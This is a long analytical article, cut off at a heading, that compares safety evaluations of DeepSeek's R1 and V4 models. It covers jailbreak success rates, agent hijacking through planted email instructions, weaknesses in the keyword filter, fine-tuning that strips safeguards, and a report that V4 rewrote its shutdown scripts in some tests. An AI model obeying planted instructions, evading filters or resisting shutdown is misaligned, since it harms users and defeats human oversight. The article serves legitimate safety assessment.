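Fifty requests are plenty to distinguish R1 from o1-preview, but not from Llama. R1 and Llama differed on only two requests, both of which Llama resisted and R1 answered. If the two models were equally resistant, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and both would favor the same model half the time. GPT-4o resisted seven requests that R1 answered. All seven differences would favor the same model by chance only once in 64 times, so GPT-4o was probably a little harder to jailbreak.

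The interval only accounts for chance in which HarmBench prompts were sampled. It doesn't measure how R1 would respond to other kinds of attack, or how closely HarmBench resembles what real attackers want.

Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming results. It sells AI Defense, a product that uses similar methods, and its article recommends that companies buy protection from outside suppliers. But Cisco also published the high attack success rates for Llama and GPT-4o, which showed that R1 was not the only leading model with weak safeguards, while most headlines mentioned only R1's 100 percent rate.

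### Why other tests gave lower rates

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that also sells security software for AI, tested R1 in the same month and got much lower rates. It compared R1 with o1, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in five categories. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives R1's results as percentages but the comparisons only as multiples, such as 11 times as many harmful answers as o1. Dividing R1's percentages by these multiples gives approximate rates for the other models:

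| Category | R1 | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, such as criminal plans | 45% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| Malicious or insecure code | 78% | 17% | 62% | 31% |
| Weapons-related science and cybersecurity | 13% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Toxic language | 6.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | almost none |
| Bias | 83% | similar to R1 | similar to R1 | 28% |

In Enkrypt's tests, R1 had the worst result in four categories and tied for worst in the fifth. But Enkrypt's summary, repeated in Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*, makes R1 look more unusual than the full results do. For each comparison, Enkrypt chose the rival that gave the largest multiple it could calculate: Claude on bias, o1 on code and harmful content, and GPT-4o on toxic language. On code, for example, it reported that R1 was four times as vulnerable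 as o1, although GPT-4o produced malicious or insecure code nearly as often as R1. Enkrypt also gave no sample sizes, so readers can't tell how much chance affected its figures.

Other security companies reported similar problems. Kela said it had jailbroken R1 in many scenarios, according to Fortune (2025). HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* reported that AppSOC also found R1 weak. Palo Alto Networks got R1 to give instructions for a simple incendiary weapon. All of these companies sell security products or services. SecurityWeek reported that some of the jailbreaks that worked on R1 were old and widely known, and that other developers had already fixed them in their own models. This suggests that DeepSeek had skipped fairly routine work.

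The lowest rate for a whole test came from *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain. They gave the same 1,260 prompts to a DeepSeek model and to a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They combined 14 harmful topics with six writing styles and five ways of persuading the model, and had software write three prompts for each combination. The software drew on news from November 2024 so that the prompts would be new, since developers can train their models on a fixed public test.

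The testers judged 151 of the DeepSeek model's answers unsafe (12.0 percent) and 15 of o3-mini's (1.2 percent). This tenfold difference is a poor measure of how the two models' refusals compare.

For the DeepSeek model, the researchers used the distilled Llama version with 70 billion parameters because the full R1 was too large for their computers. This version had not received R1's harmlessness training, so their result applies to the distilled model rather than the full R1. Many people ran the distilled model because it needs much less hardware.

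OpenAI's model also had help from a filter. The researchers tested o3-mini through OpenAI's API, which apparently blocked 565 prompts (44.8 percent) before they reached the model. The researchers counted all of these as safe. Of the remaining 695 prompts, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely, or 2.2 percent. The filter had probably removed many of the worst prompts, so o3-mini's rate could have been higher without it. The DeepSeek model ran on a private machine without any filter.

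GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and unknown, and the researchers checked the last two groups by hand. They confirmed 148 of the 161 DeepSeek answers that GPT-3.5 had marked unsafe, but only 13 of 20 for o3-mini. Nobody checked the answers it had marked safe, so both models may have given more unsafe answers than were counted. The researchers also warned that another team might judge some answers differently. In one case about civilian use of firearms, they thought European readers would be more disapproving than people in countries where gun ownership is common.

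The same paper contains a fairer comparison, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the researchers had tested on these prompts before OpenAI's API had the filter. GPT-3.5 marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, compared with 161 of the DeepSeek model's. By that measure the DeepSeek model was two to three times as likely to give an unsafe answer, not ten times. The researchers also found that its unsafe answers were more clear-cut and detailed than o3-mini's. They had a connection to OpenAI, whose safety testing programme gave them access to o3-mini, but they published their data so that others could check it.

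The Spanish team's 12 percent is compatible with Cisco's 100 percent because the Spanish team tried each prompt once, while Cisco's software kept looking for a wording that worked. Both rates are useful if the reader knows that Cisco's describes a persistent attacker, who will get further than a casual one. A drawback of Cisco's method is that a model that gives in at once gets the same 100 percent score as one that gives in after many attempts.

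Attack success rates also give very different harms equal weight. In HarmBench, a request to violate copyright counts as much as one about chemical weapons. Two models with the same overall rate could therefore differ a great deal in how dangerous their answers are.

### The government's test

CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested R1, the May update R1-0528 and V3.1, DeepSeek's newest main model at the time. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than using the company's API, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its results therefore don't reflect any filters the company may apply through its API.

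When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, published these figures in a summary titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The summary describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, even though V3.1 was three months newer, so DeepSeek seems to have made no steady progress on jailbreaks during 2025.

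The gap of 86 percentage points is too large to come from chance in a test of any reasonable size. OpenAI and Anthropic offer GPT-5 and Opus 4 only as hosted services, so filters may explain part of the gap. Filters can hardly explain all of it, because OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model. If the 8 percent is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the others answered none.

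An attacker using search software like Cisco's would probably have succeeded against GPT-5 and Opus 4 more than 8 percent of the time, because developers can train a model to resist a common technique without making it resistant to new ones. The result still suggests that American developers had dealt with a well-known attack and DeepSeek had not. Eight months earlier, Cisco had jailbroken GPT-4o nearly as easily as R1. The two tests used different attacks, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but most likely the gap widened because the American models got better while DeepSeek's stayed about the same.

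CAISI was hardly neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" in which "American AI dominates". An agency in that position could choose tests that favor American models. But CAISI doesn't report bad results for every Chinese model. In a 2026 evaluation, it wrote that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

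Anyone with a little skill could get round R1's refusals, a finding about as well established as any in this field. The best reason to trust it is that testers with opposing interests agree. Cisco had a product to sell, and CAISI had a political task. DeepSeek had reason to make its own model look good, yet when it tested R1 with jailbreaks and no filters, 85.9 percent of responses were unsafe. The exact figures depend on the attack.

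Jailbreak tests also leave out the simplest way to get past an open-weight model's refusals, which is to train them away. CAISI warned in its GLM-5.2 report that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusory Safety* that fine-tuning easily removed the safeguards of R1, and also those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune through the developers' own services. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore matters most when people use an unmodified model through an app or another company's website, and is much less of an obstacle to a skilled attacker who has the weights.

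### Agents that follow planted instructions

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which the user is the victim. As CAISI describes it, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails, websites or code files, hoping the agent will follow them. For instance, someone might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. A safe agent treats that instruction as part of the text to summarise.

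Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on the user's login details.

A ratio like this doesn't show how often the attacks worked. An agent 12 times as likely to obey as its rivals might obey 12 percent of the time to their 1 percent, or 60 percent to their 5. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email would need to know the actual rate.

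There is also less evidence than for jailbreaks. Neither Cisco nor the Spanish team tested agents, and Enkrypt published no results on them. The closest independent support is LatticeFlow's finding that two of the smaller distilled models were prone to goal hijacking, but this is weak support because those models were trained differently from R1-0528. The finding about agents is still plausible, because R1 was a chatbot first. Learning to ignore instructions in a document takes specific training, and DeepSeek doesn't mention any in its account of how R1 was trained.

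This weakness often matters more to businesses than jailbreaks do. A firm whose employees have no wish to build weapons can accept a model that would help them do it, but their good intentions don't protect the firm if a stranger's email can take over the agent.

### Political censorship

In CAISI's third safety and security test, which used a set of "politically sensitive questions", DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI, an American government agency, decided which statements counted as misleading, and people in China and elsewhere might dispute some of its choices.

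Anthropic also reported a consistent bias in R1 towards the Communist Party. Dyos wrote that DeepSeek's chatbot changed the subject when users asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, though it answered accurately after one user reworded the question. CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. It found similar censorship in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking when it asked questions in Chinese, but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Testing a model only in English can therefore miss much of its censorship.

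CAISI tested downloaded weights, so the bias it measured came from the model's training, not from filters on DeepSeek's website. R1 had learned to avoid certain subjects, whether because DeepSeek intended it or because the model absorbed the bias from Chinese texts, yet jailbreaks could get it to answer requests about malware and weapons.

The tests can't show whether DeepSeek made its political safeguards stronger than its other safeguards, because they did not test both in the same way. CAISI measured political bias in the models' answers to sensitive questions, but used a jailbreak for the malicious requests. The example from Dyos suggests that R1's political refusals could also be bypassed with little effort. A fair comparison would use the same jailbreak on both kinds of question.

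### Whether the answers would have helped

Cisco counted an "affirmative answer" as a success, so its results show that R1 was willing to help with something dangerous, but not that its instructions would have worked. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can give one group of people the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a task. None of these testers reported such an experiment with R1.

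Enkrypt's weapons category, for example, is labeled CBRN, which normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but Enkrypt defines it as graduate-level chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. One of the answers Enkrypt published describes how mustard gas damages DNA, which, as Computer Weekly pointed out, scientists have known for years. The answer covers the effects of the gas rather than how to make it, and a toxicology student might well need the same explanation. If many of Enkrypt's other successes were similar, its 13 percent figure has little to do with weapons.

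Anthropic's tests came closer to measuring real danger. The company regularly checks whether models will give information about biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks, according to Nerdschalk's *Anthropic CEO claims DeepSeek AI failed critical bioweapons safety test*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Jordan Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast in early February 2025 that DeepSeek's result was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and that the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", as TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quoted him.

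Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim at the time. Amodei did not name the DeepSeek model or describe the test, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’ on a critical bioweapons data*. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he argued for tighter chip controls in the same interview.

Seven months later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave numbers from a test of R1-0528 in written answers to an American congressional committee. Anthropic had asked the model 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. According to Clark's *Questions for the Record* (2025), R1-0528 refused 4 of the questions, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

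These results are less one-sided than Amodei's remarks. R1-0528 did have some blocks, though he may have had a different model in mind. In Anthropic's own test, the Claude models answered 11 and 12 of the 24 questions, or about half, although the congresswoman who asked Clark about the tests had assumed that models like Claude consistently refuse such requests. The difference between R1-0528 and the Claude models is probably real, since a gap of eight or nine questions out of 24 would rarely arise by chance. But the test is small, and Anthropic chose the questions and did not publish them. Withholding questions about biological weapons is sensible, but it means that no independent group has repeated the test.

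Clark also reported that R1 and R1-0528 lacked abilities that would create "materially new national security risks". Anthropic had nothing to gain from admitting this, since it was arguing for tougher controls on DeepSeek in the same document, so the admission is more believable than the company's criticisms. R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 on Anthropic's biology tests. Its cyber skills had improved, but it was generally behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

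In January 2025, R1 was willing to discuss biological weapons but offered little practical help in building one. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, notes that developers had also judged their earlier leading models not capable enough to cause extreme harm.

The distinction matters less for harms that need no rare knowledge. Someone who wants to harass a colleague, write scam emails or invent a false news story needs little beyond a model that won't refuse. R1's weak refusals were a problem here, but R1 added little to what was already available, since Cisco had found Llama 3.1 405B almost as easy to jailbreak and people could download that too.

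Amodei told Schneider that a model's power matters more for security than whether its weights are open, and that a weak model is no cause for concern either way. By that standard, R1's safeguards were a warning about later models. Adler made a similar argument in May 2025, after Anthropic released Claude 4. He expected AI that could help people build biological weapons to arrive soon and become widely available not long afterwards. Anthropic estimated that R1-0528 was about six months behind the American frontier in most areas. If that lag held, open-weight models would match Claude 4 by about the end of 2025.

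## DeepSeek's own safety tests and the filters on its hosted service

DeepSeek published no safety evaluation when it released R1 in January 2025. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reported only one result related to safety, which was that safety training had lowered R1's score on a test of factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7 percent, worse than V3, because it refused to answer some of the questions after the training. DeepSeek estimated that R1 could otherwise have scored more than 70 percent.

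DeepSeek came closest to answering its critics eight months later, on 17 September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper and DeepSeek added a long safety report to the supplement. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek admits that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning makes such plans more workable. The company rates the safety of the model alone as "moderate", comparable to GPT-4o's, but claims a "superior standard" for R1 combined with the filter on its hosted service.

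### How the filter works

DeepSeek calls the filter its risk control system. It works in four steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that are common in unsafe or ethically sensitive conversations.
2. If a keyword matches, the software flags the conversation as potentially unsafe.
3. It inserts the user's question and R1's answer into a prepared review prompt and sends this to V3, which acts as the reviewer.
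4. V3 compares the answer with eleven safety standards and lists the numbers of any that the answer violates, or −1 if there are none. The system then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

In the review prompt, DeepSeek warns V3 about jailbreaks such as role-play and leading questions, and tells it to count unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. The standards forbid help with weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals, hacking and fraud. Some other rules have little to do with what American testers usually mean by safety. Answers must comply with local policies, must not explain how to bypass network restrictions, and must not predict an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months.

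The keyword check covers only the user's message, so a harmful request that avoids the listed words would never reach V3, however dangerous R1's answer was. Reviewing only flagged conversations saves computing power, and DeepSeek says it chose V3 as the reviewer to balance effectiveness and efficiency. V3 can review an answer only after R1 has written it, so users may sometimes read part of an answer before it disappears.

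According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek printed the review prompt in full and advised developers who run downloaded copies of R1 to add similar protection to their own applications. Nobody knows how many followed this advice. By the time DeepSeek gave it, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Scientific American.

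### Six public benchmarks

DeepSeek compared R1 and V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 72B. It used six public tests:

- Simple Safety Tests: plain requests about subjects such as scams, child abuse and suicide
- BBQ: questions that reveal bias, for example about age, religion or disability
- Anthropic Red Team: prompts from people who tried to get harmful answers out of an Anthropic model
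- XSTest: harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse
- Do-Not-Answer: requests covering 61 types of risk
- HarmBench: the collection that Cisco used

In April 2025, DeepSeek copied the scores for the first four tests from HELM, an independent leaderboard at Stanford University. It ran Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench itself. Higher scores indicate safer behavior. The column for the first five tests is calculated from DeepSeek's figures.

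| Model | First five tests, average | HarmBench | All six, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.8 | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 95.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.8 | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| V3 with filter | 96.4 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| V3 without filter | 96.4 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| R1 with filter | 96.1 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| R1 without filter | 96.1 | 35.0 | 85.9 |

The news site tech360.tv reported that R1 and V3 had "slightly higher-than-average safety scores". With the filter, both do score above the four comparison models' average of 93.9, but without it R1 has the lowest score in the table.

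Neither average is very informative. On the first five tests, all the models score within about two points of each other, so the ranking depends almost entirely on HarmBench. HarmBench is also the only test for which DeepSeek gave separate scores with and without the filter. For the other tests, it used the same scores in both averages.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about copyright. When asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", for example, R1 wrote them instead of refusing. Some of its failures were therefore less alarming than a score of 35 suggests. But the other models were asked the same questions, and V3 scored 67 without the filter. R1's visible reasoning also lowered its score, which rose to 58 without the filter when DeepSeek left the reasoning out of the assessment.

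### The company's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, and translated the questions into English for a total of 1,120. The topics fall into four groups: discrimination, crime, harm to people, and ethics. The ethics group includes fidelity in marriage and honesty in schoolwork. DeepSeek's description of the topics covers terrorism, drugs and cybercrime but does not mention biological or chemical weapons, the subject that worried Anthropic most.

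GPT-4o sorted the answers into three classes. A safe answer dealt with the question and warned about the risks, an unsafe one broke the standards, and a rejection was a bare refusal or a block by the filter. DeepSeek checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in more than 95 percent of cases.

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with the same questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe or rejected:

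| Model | Plain: unsafe | Plain: rejected | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
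| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |

DeepSeek classed R1 without the filter as "relatively unsafe" because the model gave unsafe answers to more than 20 percent of the plain questions. DeepSeek put GPT-4o in the same class. R1 without the filter did only slightly worse than GPT-4o on these questions, even though the results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models include whatever filters those companies use.

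DeepSeek's comments on individual topics are more favorable than its test results justify. It wrote that R1 performed exceptionally well on questions about crime, but without the filter R1 answered 28.9 percent of them unsafely, more than any other model in the comparison. The praise fits only the hosted service, where the filter lowered the rate to 6.6 percent.

### Fifty languages

DeepSeek then had its questions translated into 50 languages, using only a sample for the less common ones, which gave it 9,330 questions. It awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. As a percentage of the maximum, the score is

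score = share safe + 0.8 × share rejected.

With the filter, R1 scored 85.9 and V3 86.5, not far behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 88.3. Without it, R1 scored 74.2 and V3 75.3, about the same as GPT-4o at 75.2. R1 scored at least 60 in every language, while GPT-4o scored below 60 in two. DeepSeek concluded that R1 had no obvious weakness in any particular language.

The formula gives a lot of credit for refusing. Applied to the plain questions in Chinese and English, it produces almost the same scores for R1 as the larger test:

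- without the filter: 69.2 + 0.8 × 5.6 = 73.7
- with the filter: 64.2 + 0.8 × 27.3 = 86.0

With the filter on, R1's score rose by 12 points, although the share of safe answers fell from 69.2 to 64.2 percent. The filter replaced many unsafe answers with refusals, but it also blocked roughly one safe answer for every three unsafe ones. A company running a public chatbot may well accept that trade-off. But the higher score doesn't mean R1 itself had become better at handling risky questions.

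*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, a March 2025 evaluation by researchers outside DeepSeek, reported a considerable gap between Chinese and English, larger than DeepSeek found in its own tests. DeepSeek's single score for each language could hide such differences on particular topics.

### How both headlines can be true

R1 scored slightly above average with the help of its filter, and that score came mostly from plain questions. Cisco got past R1's safeguards on 100 percent of requests, but it used jailbreaks and kept searching until one worked. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also found that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful questions well but that their safeguards were brittle under jailbreaks.

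DeepSeek's own numbers make Cisco's result unsurprising. Suppose a randomly chosen jailbreak template works on R1 without a filter 85.9 percent of the time, and that every attempt is independent. The chance of getting an unsafe answer to all 50 requests within k attempts each is

(1 − 0.141ᵏ)⁵⁰.

That is about 0.05 percent with one attempt per request, 37 percent with two and 87 percent with three. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, and DeepSeek's questions differ from Cisco's. Still, an attacker wouldn't have needed many attempts per request to reach 100 percent.

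The jailbreak results also undermine the "moderate" rating in *Nature*. Without a filter, R1's safety was close to GPT-4o's on plain questions and across the 50 languages, but under jailbreaks R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. CAISI tested downloaded weights, which don't include the hosted service's filter, so it measured R1 where it was weakest.

With the filter, 4.3 percent of answers to jailbreaks were unsafe, compared with 8.5 percent of answers to plain questions. Many jailbreaks are probably easy for the reviewer to recognise, and its prompt includes an instruction to look for them. But DeepSeek used a fixed collection of templates, so the low rate is good evidence that the filter stops familiar jailbreaks and much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Someone who learned how the filter works could avoid its keywords or try new wordings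 until one got through. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a researcher's critique of the *Nature* paper, similarly describes the safety evaluation as thorough but entirely static.

DeepSeek says open-weight models, including its own and Qwen, are more vulnerable because downloaded copies lack a filter. The filter greatly reduced R1's rate of unsafe answers, which partly supports the open-release explanation. But under jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers about as often as GPT-4o and only slightly more often than Claude. If DeepSeek tested Qwen without a filter, open weights alone can't explain why R1 did so much worse. V3 also has open weights, and without the filter it gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1.

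### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek copied the HELM scores in April 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month after R1, so the published tests can't show what DeepSeek knew when it released R1. It may have run other tests before the release, but it has not published any. It also doesn't give a date for the filter, so the results don't show how well the service was protected in January.

Peer review seems to have improved the disclosure. DeepSeek added details about safety and training data in response to the referees' comments, according to Scientific American. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, told tech360.tv that the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing. The site also mentioned red-team tests based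 on an Anthropic framework. These were the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, with scores taken from HELM, rather than attacks on R1 by people DeepSeek had hired.

Referees can ask for missing information and object to claims that the data don't support, but they don't usually repeat the experiments, so the results are still DeepSeek's own. The unfavourable results are the easiest to believe, partly because other researchers found similar problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, also found signs that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. When prompted, R1 wrote jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta.

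*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used questions based on the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI services. R1 scored 71 percent and V3 84 percent. R1 was therefore the weaker model by Chinese criteria too, which makes it harder to dismiss its poor results as a product of American expectations. DeepSeek's claim to a superior standard rests on its figures for the filter, which none of these studies confirms.

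The *Nature* evaluation also leaves out most frontier risks, the dangers that come with very capable models, such as serious help with biological weapons, large-scale cyber attacks, or AI systems that copy themselves and escape human control. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of such risks without publishing it. According to Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, nobody outside the company knows what the evaluation covered or when it took place, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

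Chang and Hsiao cite a commercial explanation for the secrecy from Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore. She argued that American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money, while a Chinese company that calls its model risky may struggle to win over regulators and investors. That is plausible, but not everyone in China was secretive. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published research that discussed self-replication risks in versions of both V3 and R1.

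If the newspaper's sources were right, DeepSeek was taking frontier risks seriously enough to test for them by September 2025. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were demanding, whether the models passed, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

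## Tests of the V4 models in 2026

DeepSeek published no safety tests when it released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the model as probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that nobody could recall the weights if a later model was. There is much more evidence about the V4 models. Two Chinese groups had tested them in detail by the end of November 2026, and DeepSeek had paid one of them. Both also looked at what the models do as agents when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

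### Refusals in the April preview

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation for the research organisation FAR.AI, that the April version of V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made plainly, but that they could bypass its safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of cases.

In July the cloud company Ubicloud compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude and two other open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. On five well-known benchmarks, Nemotron averaged 93.55 out of 100 and came within 1.4 points of Claude, while V4 Pro averaged 78.90. V4 Pro's lowest score was 59.02, on a test where Nemotron got 99.41. Three of the four models refused 96 to 99 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used on R1. The exception was evidently V4 Pro, which scored below 96 on every test.

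Ubicloud is a vendor rather than a safety laboratory, and familiar benchmarks are the easiest for a developer to prepare for. The comparison is still useful because Nvidia is an American company that also releases model weights. Nemotron's scores suggest that a developer can release a model's weights and still train it to refuse more reliably than DeepSeek had by April.

### The August version

DeepSeek then commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, to evaluate its next version, V4-Pro-0813. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026, compared this August version with the April one, two other Chinese open-weight models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

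The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 measured how it tends to behave, and seven measured how well its safeguards withstand attack. They covered five areas of risk:

| Area | Findings on the August version |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Can help people find and exploit security flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
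| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may make some specialist knowledge easier to get |
| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but did not match the strongest models tested on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than other models |
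| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in some tests |

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best closed models and the best open-weight models. This fits the lag of about eight months that CAISI had measured for the April version. The August release therefore probably added little to what a malicious person could already get, since more dangerous models were available for download. DeepSeek could no longer defend a release on these grounds if it caught up with the other open-weight developers.

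A model can beat people on a written biology test without helping anyone do the work in a laboratory, and Le Monde Informatique notes that the results do not show that the model can help with every stage of developing a weapon. But Concordia AI was more worried about V4 Pro than Anthropic had been about R1. Anthropic's Jack Clark had said that R1 created no materially new risks to national security.

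Concordia AI found that safety had improved substantially since April, but resistance to jailbreaks remained poor. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's defences, lowered V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area.

Concordia then repeated the tests with guardrails, which are protections added around the model. These raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area with the smallest gain, the attacks had lowered the model's score by about 40 points or more, so even with guardrails it remained more than 20 points below its score before the attacks. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

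Some customers did not have that protection. DeepSeek began offering developers its own optional safety check only 13 days before Concordia published the report. Before the check was available, companies that built products on DeepSeek's API had to add their own guardrails or go without.

### The terms of the commission

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the evaluation, but Concordia AI says that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results itself. The two companies agreed on the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome. DeepSeek also promised not to review, change or veto the findings, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

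These terms are fairly strong because DeepSeek gave up the right to review a draft as well as the veto, and a client who reads a draft can press for gentler wording. The published findings are unflattering enough to suggest that DeepSeek kept its promise.

The terms do not remove every source of bias. Concordia sells consulting services, and in September it worked with Z.ai on the risks of the GLM models, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. An evaluator that depends on developers for business has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even when no fee depends on a result. Concordia was also comparing one client's model with another's.

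Concordia's access was limited too. It tested the model only through the API, so it could not examine the training data or the model's internal workings. The evaluation came out more than three months after DeepSeek released the weights, so a bad result could not have stopped the release, though the evaluation could still inform users and influence later models.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had no such contract with DeepSeek. It tested V4.1-Flash-1017, the October version of DeepSeek's newer model, and says it received no money, free computing or private access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun did help Tencent, DeepSeek's largest outside investor, assess the risks of Tencent's own Hy4 model. This is a much weaker connection than a direct payment, so the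 broad agreement between the two groups is more informative than either report alone.

### What changes when people have the weights

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than behind a guarded API. Downloaded copies lack these guardrails, and a malicious user can also train away the model's refusals, as Murphy and colleagues had shown with R1. Concordia's researchers warned that people with enough technical knowledge could bypass the improvements made since April, according to dnoticias.pt. But Concordia tested the model only as DeepSeek served it, so even its results without guardrails include all the refusals that DeepSeek had trained into the model. Those results are therefore closer to a best case than a worst case for downloaded copies.

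The August improvements also don't change copies of the April version that people already have, so anyone who wants the weaker safeguards can keep using those. People who want the newer model's abilities can download it and retrain it to weaken its safeguards. Because the main protection against such users is the limit of the model's abilities, capability tests matter more than refusal scores for an open-weight model.

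### Harm without a harmful request

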